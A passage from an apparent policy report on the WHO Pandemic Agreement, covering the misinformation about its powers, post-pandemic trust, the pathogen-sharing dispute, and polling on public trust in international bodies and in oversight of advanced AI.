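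The other legal terms also favour reluctant states. Two governments in a dispute go to arbitration only if both agree in writing. A party may attach reservations that do not defeat the agreement's purpose, and after two years it may give a year's notice and leave. Amendments bind only the states that accept them. The only exception is for new annexes on procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters, which the parties may decide will bind any state that does not opt out within six months.

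The agreement is modest as a treaty on existential risk. It mainly covers natural outbreaks and fair access to medicines. The worst pandemics people worry about would come from engineered pathogens, which it addresses only in a few general phrases about biosafety and biosecurity. It met opposition even though it requires fairly little of countries.

### How the claim of a power grab spread

The claim that the WHO was about to seize control of national health policy began with the International Health Regulations, not the Pandemic Agreement. The regulations are binding rules on how states report and respond to disease that crosses borders, and the WHO's members had last rewritten them in 2005. In January 2022 the Biden administration proposed amendments, mostly to make governments report outbreaks faster. That May the Fox News host Tucker Carlson told his viewers that the WHO would gain power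 over intimate aspects of their lives. The former congresswoman Michele Bachmann made similar claims.

People soon began to tell the story about the treaty. In Britain, more than 150,000 people signed a petition for a referendum on the treaty, and MPs debated the petition in April 2023. Elon Musk wrote in March 2023 that countries should not cede authority to the WHO. By that summer, according to DW's *No, the WHO isn't trying to grab pandemic 'lockdown powers'* (2023), nationalist conservatives in the United States and Britain were warning that the treaty threatened sovereignty, and *The Telegraph* had reported that British ministers feared it could impose lockdowns. Some people linked the claim to older stories about the Great Reset and digital identity.

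A year later the subject had changed from lockdowns to vaccines. Think Global Health, a site run by the Council on Foreign Relations, traced the sovereignty claim in May 2024 to MPs on the Conservative right and politicians close to the UK Independence Party (UKIP). It also accused *The Telegraph* of falsely reporting that Britain would have to hand over 20 per cent of its vaccines, and it linked the story to a campaign against the treaty by the former UKIP leader Nigel Farage. (Its article's authors had advised the WHO's leadership on the talks, so they were not neutral, but they were right about the text.)

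In the United States, the opposition spread to politicians who could reject a treaty. On 1 May 2024, all 49 Republican senators, 15 more than it takes to block a treaty, wrote to President Biden. They urged him not to join any pandemic agreement and insisted that joining one would require the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Louisiana passed a law that year declaring that the WHO, the UN and the World Economic Forum have no power in the state. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, was a prominent sceptic of pandemic policy, and his government forced the committee vote in May 2025 on a text that would otherwise have passed without one.

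The claim was false for every published draft of the agreement, but it had some basis in changes to the health regulations that governments proposed in 2022. Some governments wanted states to commit to following the WHO's recommendations in an emergency, and one proposal deleted the word "non-binding" from the definition of a recommendation. The WHO would still have had no means of enforcing its advice, but readers of those proposals had a reason to object, and an expert committee reviewing them for the WHO also advised against making recommendations binding. Negotiators dropped the idea before the Assembly adopted a milder set of amendments in June 2024.

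### The critics' better argument

In January 2024, WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus blamed "fake news, lies, and conspiracy theories" for endangering the talks. Kevin Bardosh, who directs research at a charity that studies the harm done by pandemic policies, replied in UnHerd (2024). He accepted that the treaty would not transfer sovereignty to the WHO but called this point "splitting hairs". International rules work mostly by setting norms. Officials agree on what a responsible government does and then write it into national emergency law. A government that departs from the norm has to explain itself.

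Supporters of the agreement make a very similar claim when they recommend it. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly* predicts that the agreement and the amended regulations will have a "normative effect" on policy, from surveillance to response measures. Supporters would be inconsistent if they promised this effect to one audience and denied it to another.

Bardosh's main example, that Britain's lockdown laws were a direct result of the 2005 regulations, is weaker. It is partly true, because Parliament updated English public health law in 2008 partly to match those regulations, and ministers used the updated powers to order the lockdowns of 2020. But the regulations did not require countries to lock down, and Sweden, which had also accepted them, never closed its society in the same way. Lockdowns probably spread mainly because governments copied China, Italy and each other within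 a few weeks. No treaty had arranged this, and a weaker WHO would not have prevented it. Bardosh also writes that the laws suspended the democratic process for two years. Parliament continued to sit, although MPs often voted on restrictions only after they had taken effect.

Bardosh has a better point about how officials answered criticism. He wanted a serious review of the harm lockdowns had done, especially to children, and he thought the WHO was treating people who asked for one as part of a disinformation campaign. In March 2020 the WHO had also wrongly announced on social media, as a "fact", that COVID-19 was not airborne. In 2021 it accepted that the virus can travel through the air beyond close range. A person who remembers this has grounds to doubt the WHO when it labels something misinformation.

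The fear of censorship has a weaker basis. The agreement requires states to give people accurate, evidence-based information and does not require them to suppress anything. The amended health regulations go a little further by listing "addressing misinformation and disinformation" among the abilities that governments should develop. The regulations don't specify how, so a government could do this by publishing better information or by pressuring social media companies.

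Negotiators could easily have answered several of these complaints, for example by requiring each party to publish an independent review of its emergency measures after a pandemic. The agreement requires parties to report on how they implement it, but not on the harm their restrictions cause.

### What the pandemic did to attitudes

At first the pandemic made most people more willing to defer to authority, despite visible anger at lockdowns. *Existential insecurity and deference to authority* (Foa and Welzel, 2023) compared surveys from eight Western democracies before and after March 2020. The surveys asked whether various ways of running the country would be good or bad.

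| Share who called it a good way to govern | Year before the pandemic | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections | 26.1% | 32.7% | 32.8% |
| Experts, not the government, making decisions | 52.0% | 59.5% | 58.4% |

Earlier changes since 1995 had been small by comparison. After adjusting for economic conditions and political instability, Foa and Welzel estimated that support for expert rule rose by 8.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rise in support for a strong leader was smaller and less certain. These are averages, and countries differed. People in Germany, Britain and Sweden wanted more government by experts and less by a strong leader.

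To find out why, Foa and Welzel used weekly British polls from November 2019 to January 2021 on whether people were satisfied with how democracy was working and whether they had felt scared or stressed in the past week. Satisfaction rose as deaths rose in the spring of 2020, fell back in the summer and rose again with the second wave. During the waves, frightened people were more satisfied with the political system than people who were not frightened. Between the waves, that link disappeared or reversed. Foa and Welzel suggest that people who face a danger they cannot deal with alone place their hopes in the authorities.

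The British measure is an imperfect gauge of deference, because someone may be satisfied with democracy only because the government is paying their wages during a lockdown. The polls also end in early 2021, before the arguments over vaccine passes and mandates, so they don't show whether the change lasted. Foa and Welzel add that a minority may have turned against public authority while average opinion moved the other way.

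Other research from the first months also found that support rose, but the explanations differ. *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2021) compared people in Western Europe who answered a survey just before their country's lockdown with people who answered just after it. Those who answered later trusted the government more. *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Schraff, 2021) used Dutch data and concluded that rising infections, not the lockdown itself, explained the increase. Schraff's explanation fits the British polls better, since satisfaction there fell back as the danger passed.

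Later studies are less encouraging for governments. *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent* (Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues, 2022) uses surveys from eight Western countries, conducted from autumn 2020 to summer 2021. People grew more tired of restrictions over time and as the rules became stricter, and less tired when deaths were higher. As individuals grew more tired, they also became more sympathetic to protests and more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. This is probably the best evidence that long restrictions, and not only the politicians who attacked them, created some of the distrust that the treaty later faced.

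Compulsion seems to have made some people less willing to cooperate. *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (Schmelz, 2021) found that Germans were less willing to follow several measures if the state enforced them than if they were voluntary, and that the difference was largest among people with little trust in the government. Rains and Richards (2024) compared American states that had mandated vaccination with states that had banned such requirements. The mandates made no detectable difference to COVID-19 vaccination, and people in the states with mandates later took fewer boosters and flu vaccines. But research on Canada, France, Italy and Germany found that vaccine passes led many people to get a first dose.

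In the longest American series, the share of adults with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5 per cent in April 2020 to 40.1 per cent in January 2024 (Perlis et al., *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 2024). The study does not show how much of the fall was due to lockdowns or mandates, and the pandemic was a fiercely partisan issue in the United States from the beginning.

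The early surveys give some support to Thiel's idea that frightened people accept more authority. But people deferred to their own governments and experts, and many stopped within a year or two. The timing of a treaty therefore matters. National leaders proposed the pandemic treaty in early 2021, when deference was still high, and most of the drafts came out in 2023 and 2024, when people were no longer afraid but were still resentful.

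### The United States leaves

President Trump first gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO in July 2020, before anyone had proposed the Pandemic Agreement. President Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office. Trump gave notice again on his first day back, 20 January 2025, and the exit took effect a year later. In his order, he complained that the WHO had mishandled COVID-19, had failed to reform, had given in to political pressure from its members and charged the United States far more than China. The order also ended American participation in the talks on the agreement.

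The treaty therefore cannot have been the main reason for leaving, which was distrust of the WHO itself, along with money and rivalry with China. Argentina's government under President Javier Milei announced in February 2025 that it would also leave, and blamed the WHO's advice for the country's very long lockdown.

The administration also had to decide whether to reject the amended health regulations, which bind every member that does not reject them in time. American officials thought the new rules would apply even after the country had left the WHO. The amendments created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", a committee of member states to oversee implementation, and a mechanism to help poorer countries find money. The WHO's recommendations stayed non-binding. On 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, the United States rejected the amendments. Robert F. Kennedy Jr.,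 the health secretary, argued that they would encourage propaganda and censorship of the kind he had seen during the pandemic. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, objected to vague wording and to a greater role for the WHO. Italy also rejected the amendments, but they took effect for most countries that September.

Opposition continued even after governments met the critics' complaints. By 2025 the agreement expressly denied the WHO any power to impose lockdowns, and governments had dropped the proposal to make the WHO's advice binding. American objections then shifted to speech, equity and vagueness. The changes probably reassured some voters, but there is no sign that any leading politician who had campaigned against the agreement came to support it.

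The eleven abstentions in May 2025 are harder to interpret. They came from governments as different as Iran, Israel, Italy, Poland, Russia and Slovakia, which are unlikely to have shared a motive. Italy's health minister said his country wanted to uphold the sovereignty of states in health matters. World Socialist Web Site's *After 4 years of negotiations, World Health Assembly adopts toothless Pandemic Agreement* (2025) adds that 59 members, including the United States, were not present for the vote. That number is large, but small delegations often miss votes and some members cannot vote because they have not paid their dues.

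American opposition continued after the withdrawal. In October, Bartee (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Nukes United Nations 'Pandemic Treaty'* that the administration had opposed a UN pandemic treaty on grounds of sovereignty and ideology. The text was probably the political declaration on pandemics that the UN General Assembly had just adopted, which is not a treaty.

### Pathogens and benefits

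The dispute that has kept the agreement out of force is about sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines made from them, and has almost nothing to do with lockdowns. To make a vaccine, a company needs a sample of the pathogen or its genetic sequence. Outbreaks often occur in poorer countries, while most of the companies are in richer ones. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2021 South African scientists quickly reported the omicron variant, and dozens of governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa.

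Article 12 of the agreement would set up a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System to make the exchange fairer. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a share of its production, with a target of 20 per cent. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production, offer the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices, and remain free to sell everything else it made. The WHO would distribute its doses according to need. The claim about British vaccines was wrong because the duty applies to the output of companies that sign contracts, not to any country's stock.

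The annex has to settle who must sign benefit-sharing contracts and when. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Cullinan, 2026) describes two camps. African governments want a "federated model", in which countries or regions keep control of their samples and data. A manufacturer would have to accept the country's or region's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before seeing any samples or data. More than 80 developing countries submitted draft contracts of this kind in December 2025. They also want companies to pay a subscription and license their products to other manufacturers.

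The European Union prefers a "hybrid" system that includes open databases, which let researchers start work sooner. Scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna had designed its vaccine within days. If researchers had needed a contract first, they might have lost weeks. But a company that can download a sequence without a contract has little reason to promise anyone a share of its vaccines. Both sides are right about the drawbacks of the other's plan, which is a large part of why compromise has been slow.

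The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, told members of the European Parliament in September 2026 that the annex was "ideologically driven" and was holding up the whole agreement. The other side sees its position as based on experience. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Algeria, speaking for the African states at the opening of the ninth round of talks in November, warned that "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of countries that supply the pathogens. Pakistan responded to the argument that companies can find sequences anyway by saying that countries share quickly when they can trace how others use their data and "see what comes back".

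Governments had meant to finish the annex by May 2026 but failed, and the Assembly gave them another year (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHA79*). In September they were still discussing basic points such as which pathogens the system covers and which laboratories and databases can take part. Delegates told Ramakrishnan (2026, *WHO*) that positions were converging and the atmosphere was calm, but both that round and the November round ended without consensus. Governments now aim to have the annex ready for the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). Countries can sign the agreement only after that, and 60 must ratify it before it takes effect. Even if governments meet this deadline, the agreement will probably not be in force before 2028.

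### Disinformation or lack of commitment

In January 2024 Nina Schwalbe, the founder of a public health think tank, told the BMJ that disinformation was a smaller obstacle to the agreement than world leaders' lack of commitment. She said leaders were not attending high-level discussions and that none of the hard issues (access to pathogens, equity, patents and money) had been resolved. Tedros and other WHO officials put more of the blame on conspiracy theories.

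Events since then mostly support Schwalbe. Pathogen sharing was unresolved in 2024 and still is nearly three years later, although the agreement has had its no-lockdown clause all that time. The developing countries that are holding out want a stronger and more binding system, which is the opposite of what the campaign against the WHO demanded. Member states reached consensus on the main text in April 2025, less than three months after the United States, where the campaign had been most successful, stopped negotiating.

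Disagreement over the annex's terms explains the delay better than a lack of commitment does. Governments have sent delegations to round after round of talks, and Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reports that every member state supported the extension in May 2026. African governments do not trust rich countries to share vaccines without a contract, and European governments do not want to burden their pharmaceutical companies or slow down research. More committed presidents might settle this faster. The WHO evidently hopes so, since its *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) appealed to them directly. But the heads of government who endorsed the UN declaration that autumn also called for a quick conclusion, and six weeks later their negotiators did not reach one.

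Schwalbe's judgement is least convincing for the United States. She was speaking before the 49 senators wrote their letter and a year before Trump gave notice for the second time that the country would leave the WHO. An agreement that needed the Senate's consent would have had no chance, and false claims about the WHO were part of the reason, though nobody can say how large a part. A treaty can survive public distrust that keeps out one country, but this one will be worth considerably less without the United States, which was the WHO's largest donor and has many of the companies whose vaccines the sharing system would need.

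### Which provisions public fear weakened

The campaign's clearest effect was the no-lockdown clause, which negotiators added during the talks. It took no power from the WHO, because no draft of the agreement had given it the power to impose lockdowns. Of the provisions that were dropped, critics can most fairly claim credit for removing the one in the health regulations that would have made the WHO's recommendations binding. The Irish news site Gript attributes the removal of contested stipulations to criticism from member states and legal observers. Many governments would have refused to be bound anyway, so the public campaign may only have made the provision easier to drop.

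The provision most likely to have been weakened by false claims is the share of vaccines for the WHO. Think Global Health reported that exaggeration in the British press had led Britain to treat the 20 per cent share as a red line. The May 2024 draft required companies to reserve the full 20 per cent. Under the final text they aim for that amount, with a fixed minimum only for the donated half and "flexibility" on the rest. The change is a loss for poorer countries, but the drug industry also had reasons to dislike a fixed quota, and the published record does not show which pressure mattered more.

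Commercial interests and ordinary bargaining explain most of the other ways the agreement was weakened. The provision on vaccine shares disappeared from one draft in 2023 and later returned. Gian Luca Burci, a professor of international law, told DW at the time that the new wording weakened the obligations on equity. Taylor reports that drug companies were fighting a proposed duty to waive exclusive rights over vaccines. Under the final agreement, companies share technology voluntarily.

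Early drafts proposed that countries review each other's readiness for a pandemic, but the final text has each state assess itself, with the WHO's help on request. Of the changes made to the drafts, this one matters most for other dangerous technologies, yet it attracted little public attention. Governments have rarely welcomed outside examiners, and they seem to have removed this provision without much prompting from their voters.

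## What opinion polls show about trust in international bodies and AI oversight

Polls show more goodwill toward international bodies than the campaign against the WHO would suggest. They are the best evidence of public opinion on these bodies, since most people who will live under the Pandemic Agreement never signed a petition for or against it.

### The UN and the WHO

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 37 countries between February and May 2026. Across these countries, a median of 55 per cent viewed the UN favourably and 37 per cent unfavourably (Fagan and Armeli, 2026, *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably*). The table gives some national figures.

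| Country | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 74% | 24% |
| Kenya | 72% | 26% |
| Indonesia | 72% | 27% |
| Germany | 66% | 32% |
| United Kingdom | 65% | 33% |
| Nigeria | 63% | 24% |
| United States | 54% | 43% |
| France | 51% | 43% |
| India | 40% | 18% |
| Pakistan | 38% | 48% |
| Japan | 36% | 59% |
| Turkey | 32% | 61% |
| Israel | 18% | 79% |

Favourable answers outnumbered unfavourable ones in 28 of the 37 countries surveyed. Poorer countries' complaints about unequal power have not turned most Kenyans or Indonesians against the UN. The survey did not cover China or Russia, whose consent most treaties on dangerous technology would need.

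Opinion of the UN has become less favourable. It fell significantly in ten countries since Pew Research Center had last asked, in 2024 or 2025, and rose only in Sri Lanka. In Nigeria it fell from 80 to 63 per cent in a year, and in South Korea from 74 to 61 per cent, the lowest figure there since 2007. In the United States it fell by only three points. The median across the 25 countries surveyed in 2025 fell from 61 per cent that year to 55 per cent in 2026, so adding countries to the survey does not fully explain the lower figure. Some of the decline is from a high point during the pandemic. In France, for example, 63 per cent were favourable in 2021 and 51 per cent in 2026. Deference to governments similarly rose with the danger and then faded.

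Opinion is also split by ideology. In the United States, 76 per cent of liberals have a favourable view of the UN, compared with 35 per cent of conservatives. Fagan and Armeli describe this gap as consistently wide, so it predates the latest fall. They find similar gaps in nine other countries, most of them rich democracies. The 41-point gap matters far more to the prospects of an American treaty than the three-point fall, because it gives Republican senators much more reason to vote no.

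Pollsters ask about the WHO less often. In the summer of 2020 Pew found that a median of 63 per cent in 14 richer countries thought the WHO had handled the pandemic well, although most people in Japan and South Korea thought it had done badly. Americans were divided by party from the start. In 2024, before the American withdrawal, about six in ten told Pew that their country benefited from belonging to the WHO, including roughly eight in ten Democrats but about four in ten Republicans.

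These questions measure a general impression, and someone can like the UN and still refuse to let its inspectors into an American laboratory.

### Citizens and elites

People who negotiate treaties tend to trust international organisations more than the public does. In *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy*, Lisa Dellmuth and colleagues (2022) compared elites' and citizens' confidence in six organisations, including the UN and the WHO, in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. They took citizens' answers from the World Values Survey, a long-running series of national surveys, and put similar questions to elites such as politicians, officials, journalists and business people. Elites had more confidence than citizens in all six organisations, and in every country except the Philippines.

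Dellmuth and colleagues explain the gap by differences between the two groups in income and education, political values, attachment to country or world, and trust in domestic institutions. The last of these matters for treaties. If people distrust the WHO partly because they distrust their own government, rewriting the WHO's powers will do little to reassure them. The gap may also cause negotiators to overestimate their own win-set, because most of the people they talk to every day are unusually friendly to international organisations. The data predate the pandemic, so they cannot show whether the gap has since widened.

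### The RAND survey

Polls on AI have mostly asked whether governments should regulate it. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, asked whom people would trust with AI. They surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the adult population.

The pollsters first asked how important it was that someone responsible should monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, those that rival or exceed human abilities. On a scale up to 10, 78 per cent of respondents chose 6 or higher and 48 per cent chose 10. The question gave the US government and a non-profit organisation as examples of who might do this, so the answers do not show support for international oversight.

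Respondents were then asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" They could choose one of seven answers: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Of the other respondents, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

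Sargent and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that many Americans see international bodies as trusted providers of AI oversight. If 30 per cent of people had answered "none of the above", for instance, half of the remainder would be only 35 per cent of the public. That share would be divided between multinational partnerships and public-private ones, and the public-private ones might be entirely American.

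The wording causes two other problems. The question is about who should *run* advanced AI, not who should inspect the companies that run it, so someone who wanted private firms to build AI under international inspection had no obvious answer to choose. "Multinational" is also an everyday word for a large company that operates in many countries, so some respondents may have been thinking of Google rather than a body like the IAEA. The paper itself refers at one point to "AI managed by multinationals".

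### What "none of the above" means

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion, but it could also mean, literally, that the respondent trusts nobody on the list. The difference matters for a treaty because people without an opinion might accept an international body if someone they respected recommended it, while people who distrust every institution would probably resist it.

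There is decent evidence that some people chose "none" because they had no view. The list had no "don't know" option, so "none" was the only answer open to them. Women and people on low incomes were less likely than men and richer people to choose a partnership over "none". Women were also more likely to answer "not sure" when Pew asked in June 2026 whether America or China was ahead in AI (37 per cent, against 29 per cent of men). Carelessness may also explain some of the answers. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, from an earlier survey about AI, found that certain kinds of non-response were more common among people who seemed inattentive, though its questions were different.

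Other findings suggest distrust of AI company leaders and elected officials. In September 2026, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *AI Governance*, a survey by the AI policy non-profit Fathom, found that only 37 per cent trusted elected officials to govern AI, while 51 per cent trusted federal agencies to do so.

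RAND's regression estimates how three attitudes, each on a ten-point scale, change the odds of choosing each option over "none", holding the other attitudes, age, income and sex constant. In the table, a number above 1 means that people who score a point higher are more likely to choose that option over "none". An asterisk marks an effect that could easily be due to chance.

| Option, compared with "none" | One point more concern for monitoring | One point more importance for US leadership | One point more concern about a Chinese lead |
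|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 1.23 | 1.18 | 0.96* |
| US government | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Public-private partnership | 1.02* | 1.28 | 1.04* |
| Private firms | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Foreign government | 0.69 | 1.27 | 1.12* |
| No oversight necessary | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.00* |

People who answered "none" were not simply uninterested in the subject. The first column shows that they cared about monitoring roughly as much as those who chose a public-private partnership, and more than those who chose private firms. The middle column looks more like indifference. Every number in it is above 1, which means that people who care less about American leadership are more likely to answer "none" whatever the alternative.

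A third possibility is that RAND left out the answer many people wanted, since its options included no scientific body. Fathom found that independent experts were the most trusted group, at 71 per cent. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 American adults who should decide how it develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations came top.

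The people who chose "None of the above" therefore probably include some who had no opinion, some who distrusted every option and some whose preferred option was missing, but nobody can tell how many of each. A survey could mostly separate these groups at little cost by offering "I don't know", "I don't trust any of these" and "someone else" as separate answers.

### Concern about AI and concern about China

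The 1.23 figure for multinational partnerships comes from a coefficient of 0.208. In this kind of regression, a coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds, so each extra point of concern for monitoring multiplies the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none" by e^0.208, or about 1.23. Five extra points multiply them by e^(5 × 0.208), or about 2.8.

If one person in a group chooses a multinational partnership for every two who answer "none", the odds of choosing the partnership are 0.5, and a third of those who give one of these two answers prefer it. Among otherwise similar people who score five points higher on monitoring, the odds would be about 1.4 and the share about 59 per cent. That is a large difference, but the survey questioned everyone only once, so it cannot show that making people more worried about AI would change their minds. People who already like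 international organisations may also tend to worry about AI.

Concern about China has the opposite effect. Each extra point of concern multiplies the odds of choosing the US government over "none" by 1.14 but does not raise the odds of choosing multinational partnerships. It therefore cuts the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over the US government by about 17 per cent (0.955 divided by 1.145, the two multipliers before rounding), and five points cut them by about 60 per cent.

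People who worry about one of these things often worry about the others. For someone who scores one point higher on all three scales, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over the US government are about 14 per cent lower. These comparisons combine several estimates and are less certain than the numbers in the table. But they suggest that a general rise in anxiety about AI would not help a treaty much if people also came to fear a Chinese lead. Sargent and colleagues think the rivalry with China may have to ease before Americans accept governance by institutions outside the United States.

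Estimates of how much Americans care about winning this race differ widely. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which uses the same survey, reports that 72 per cent rated American leadership at 6 or higher out of 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent called it extremely or very important, including 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats. The different scales probably explain much of the gap, though the surveys were also more than a year apart. A rating of 6 is barely above the middle, and many people who gave it would have told Pew "somewhat important", the answer chosen by 34 per cent of Pew's respondents.

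### Support for rules at home

American support for regulating AI is unusually broad for a political issue. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and that 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent held this view in October 2026. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for their government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

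The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is a tougher test, because the 1,007 likely voters it polled had to choose between policies. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and to a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66 to 21. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17. Democrats and Republicans were only two to six points apart on the main safety questions.

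Nearly all of these questions are about domestic rules only. The answers show that Americans believe there is a danger, which removes one obstacle to a treaty, but not that they want other countries or an international body to help set the rules. Support also depends heavily on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's results, 63 per cent of voters supported a ban on more powerful AI when the only other choice was no regulation, but only 21 per cent did when they could choose safety standards instead. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore both truthfully claim that most voters agree with them. For the same reason, polls about a treaty should offer strong national rules as an alternative, but they seldom do.

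Majorities for stricter AI rules shrink when people are asked to give up America's lead, though not always by much. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found in April that most voters would still choose stricter rules. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported a September Politico poll in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. Wanting to keep it can be rational even for someone who thinks AI might kill everyone, if they expect China to go ahead anyway. A treaty that also bound China would remove that reason, but neither poll question mentioned one.

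### Questions about international agreements

A handful of polls do ask about international arrangements.

| Poll | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, and an international agency to enforce it | 74% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Coordinating AI standards with allies | 55% |
| Fathom, 2026 | International coordination on artificial general intelligence (AGI), instead of full US control of its own course | 49% |
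| Fathom, 2026 | International cooperation on AI, with no cost mentioned | 47% |
| Fathom, 2026 | The same, if the United States must cede control | 34% |

The last two rows come from Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), which describes a survey of 2,036 people in January and February. In the same survey, 83 per cent supported slowing the development of AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, until people understood the risks better. Only 49 per cent preferred international coordination, while 41 per cent preferred full American control, and Republicans were the only group to favour control. Support for cooperation fell by more than a quarter once the question mentioned ceding control. But "control" is vague, and a respondent could take ceding it to mean accepting a few inspections or letting foreigners decide what American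 companies build.

The AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating with allies, which leaves out China, the country whose participation would matter most. Fifty-five per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans supported coordination. Gallup has also found majority support for developing AI in cooperation with other countries, but that is very different from agreeing to limits on it.

The most demanding proposal in the table, a treaty banning weapons that can fire without human control and an agency to enforce it, is also the most popular. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at the University of Maryland briefed 1,202 adults on these weapons and showed them arguments for and against the treaty. Experts on both sides had checked the arguments. Between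 60 and 64 per cent found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who ignored it. Even so, 74 per cent favoured the treaty and the enforcement agency, down from 81 per cent in 2024. Support was similar among Republicans (75 per cent) and Democrats (77 per cent), and was 71 per cent in the most Republican states, whose senators would be the most likely to block the treaty.

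A ban on autonomous weapons is easier to support than limits on AI in general, because most people have no use for such weapons, but the difference from Fathom's 34 per cent is still striking. Fathom asked Americans about giving up something of their own, while the Maryland question described a rule that would apply to everyone. Polls on atomic energy in 1946 showed the same pattern. Supporters of a treaty would do well to talk about what China must accept, as opponents will talk about the concessions required of America.

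Polls from other countries are less encouraging about the United States and China, the two states that matter most. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 55 per cent of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Trust in one's own country ranged from 89 per cent in India to 22 per cent in Greece, and Americans were almost evenly divided about theirs. The results suggest that a treaty that relied on American and Chinese promises would meet considerable suspicion, and that people might welcome an inspectorate independent of both countries. They might also dislike the inspectorate, since Pew did not ask about the UN or a new AI agency.

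### Intensity, knowledge and hostile campaigns

A poll gives equal weight to someone who mildly agrees and someone who will phone a senator every day for a month. The homeschooling parents who phoned to oppose the Disabilities Convention in 2012 were a small minority. Polls on AI offer few clues about who would do the same. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans want their government to keep AI under human control, but about as many want it to protect workers, and respondents did not have to choose between the two. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether respondents had ever voted against a candidate because of AI policy, or would do so over a treaty.

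Pollsters also ask about subjects that respondents know little about. In India, 41 per cent had no opinion of the UN. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 36 per cent of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and 33 per cent were not sure. But the strongest publicly available models come from American companies. The mistaken belief that China is ahead could raise support for a treaty, because a country that is behind gains from a freeze, or lower it, because people who think they are losing may want to catch up first.

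The same public can therefore appear to hold quite different views depending on which answers a poll offers. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28 per cent, just ahead of the states and Congress. The poll offered no international option. The industry's lead is hard to reconcile with the distrust of AI company leaders that Quinnipiac found, unless many people chose the least bad option listed.

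The largest gap in the evidence is how public support would change once a treaty had organised opponents. The Maryland survey comes closest to testing this, since its respondents read the best arguments against the proposal. But they read them calmly, alongside the best arguments in favour, and without politicians they admired urging them to oppose it. The large majority for world federation in 1948 did not last. Survey experiments can test some of the arguments a campaign would use, but not the effect of hearing them every day for a year.

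Democrats and Republicans in the United States currently hold similar views on the dangers of AI, and Ortutay and Sanders report that few people think either party is better at handling it. Liberals and conservatives, however, disagree sharply about the UN. Opponents of an AI treaty would therefore have strong reason to shift the argument from AI to the UN, and supporters have some reason to leave the UN's name off the body that inspects compliance.

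## What survey experiments show about support for treaties and world government

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different wordings, so the groups should be alike on average in everything except what they read. If their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the wording must have caused the difference. This method can show which part of a proposal people object to and which arguments would change their minds. An ordinary poll, such as the one in which Sargent and colleagues asked Americans who should run advanced AI, can't show this because everyone gets the same question.

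### World government in 17 countries

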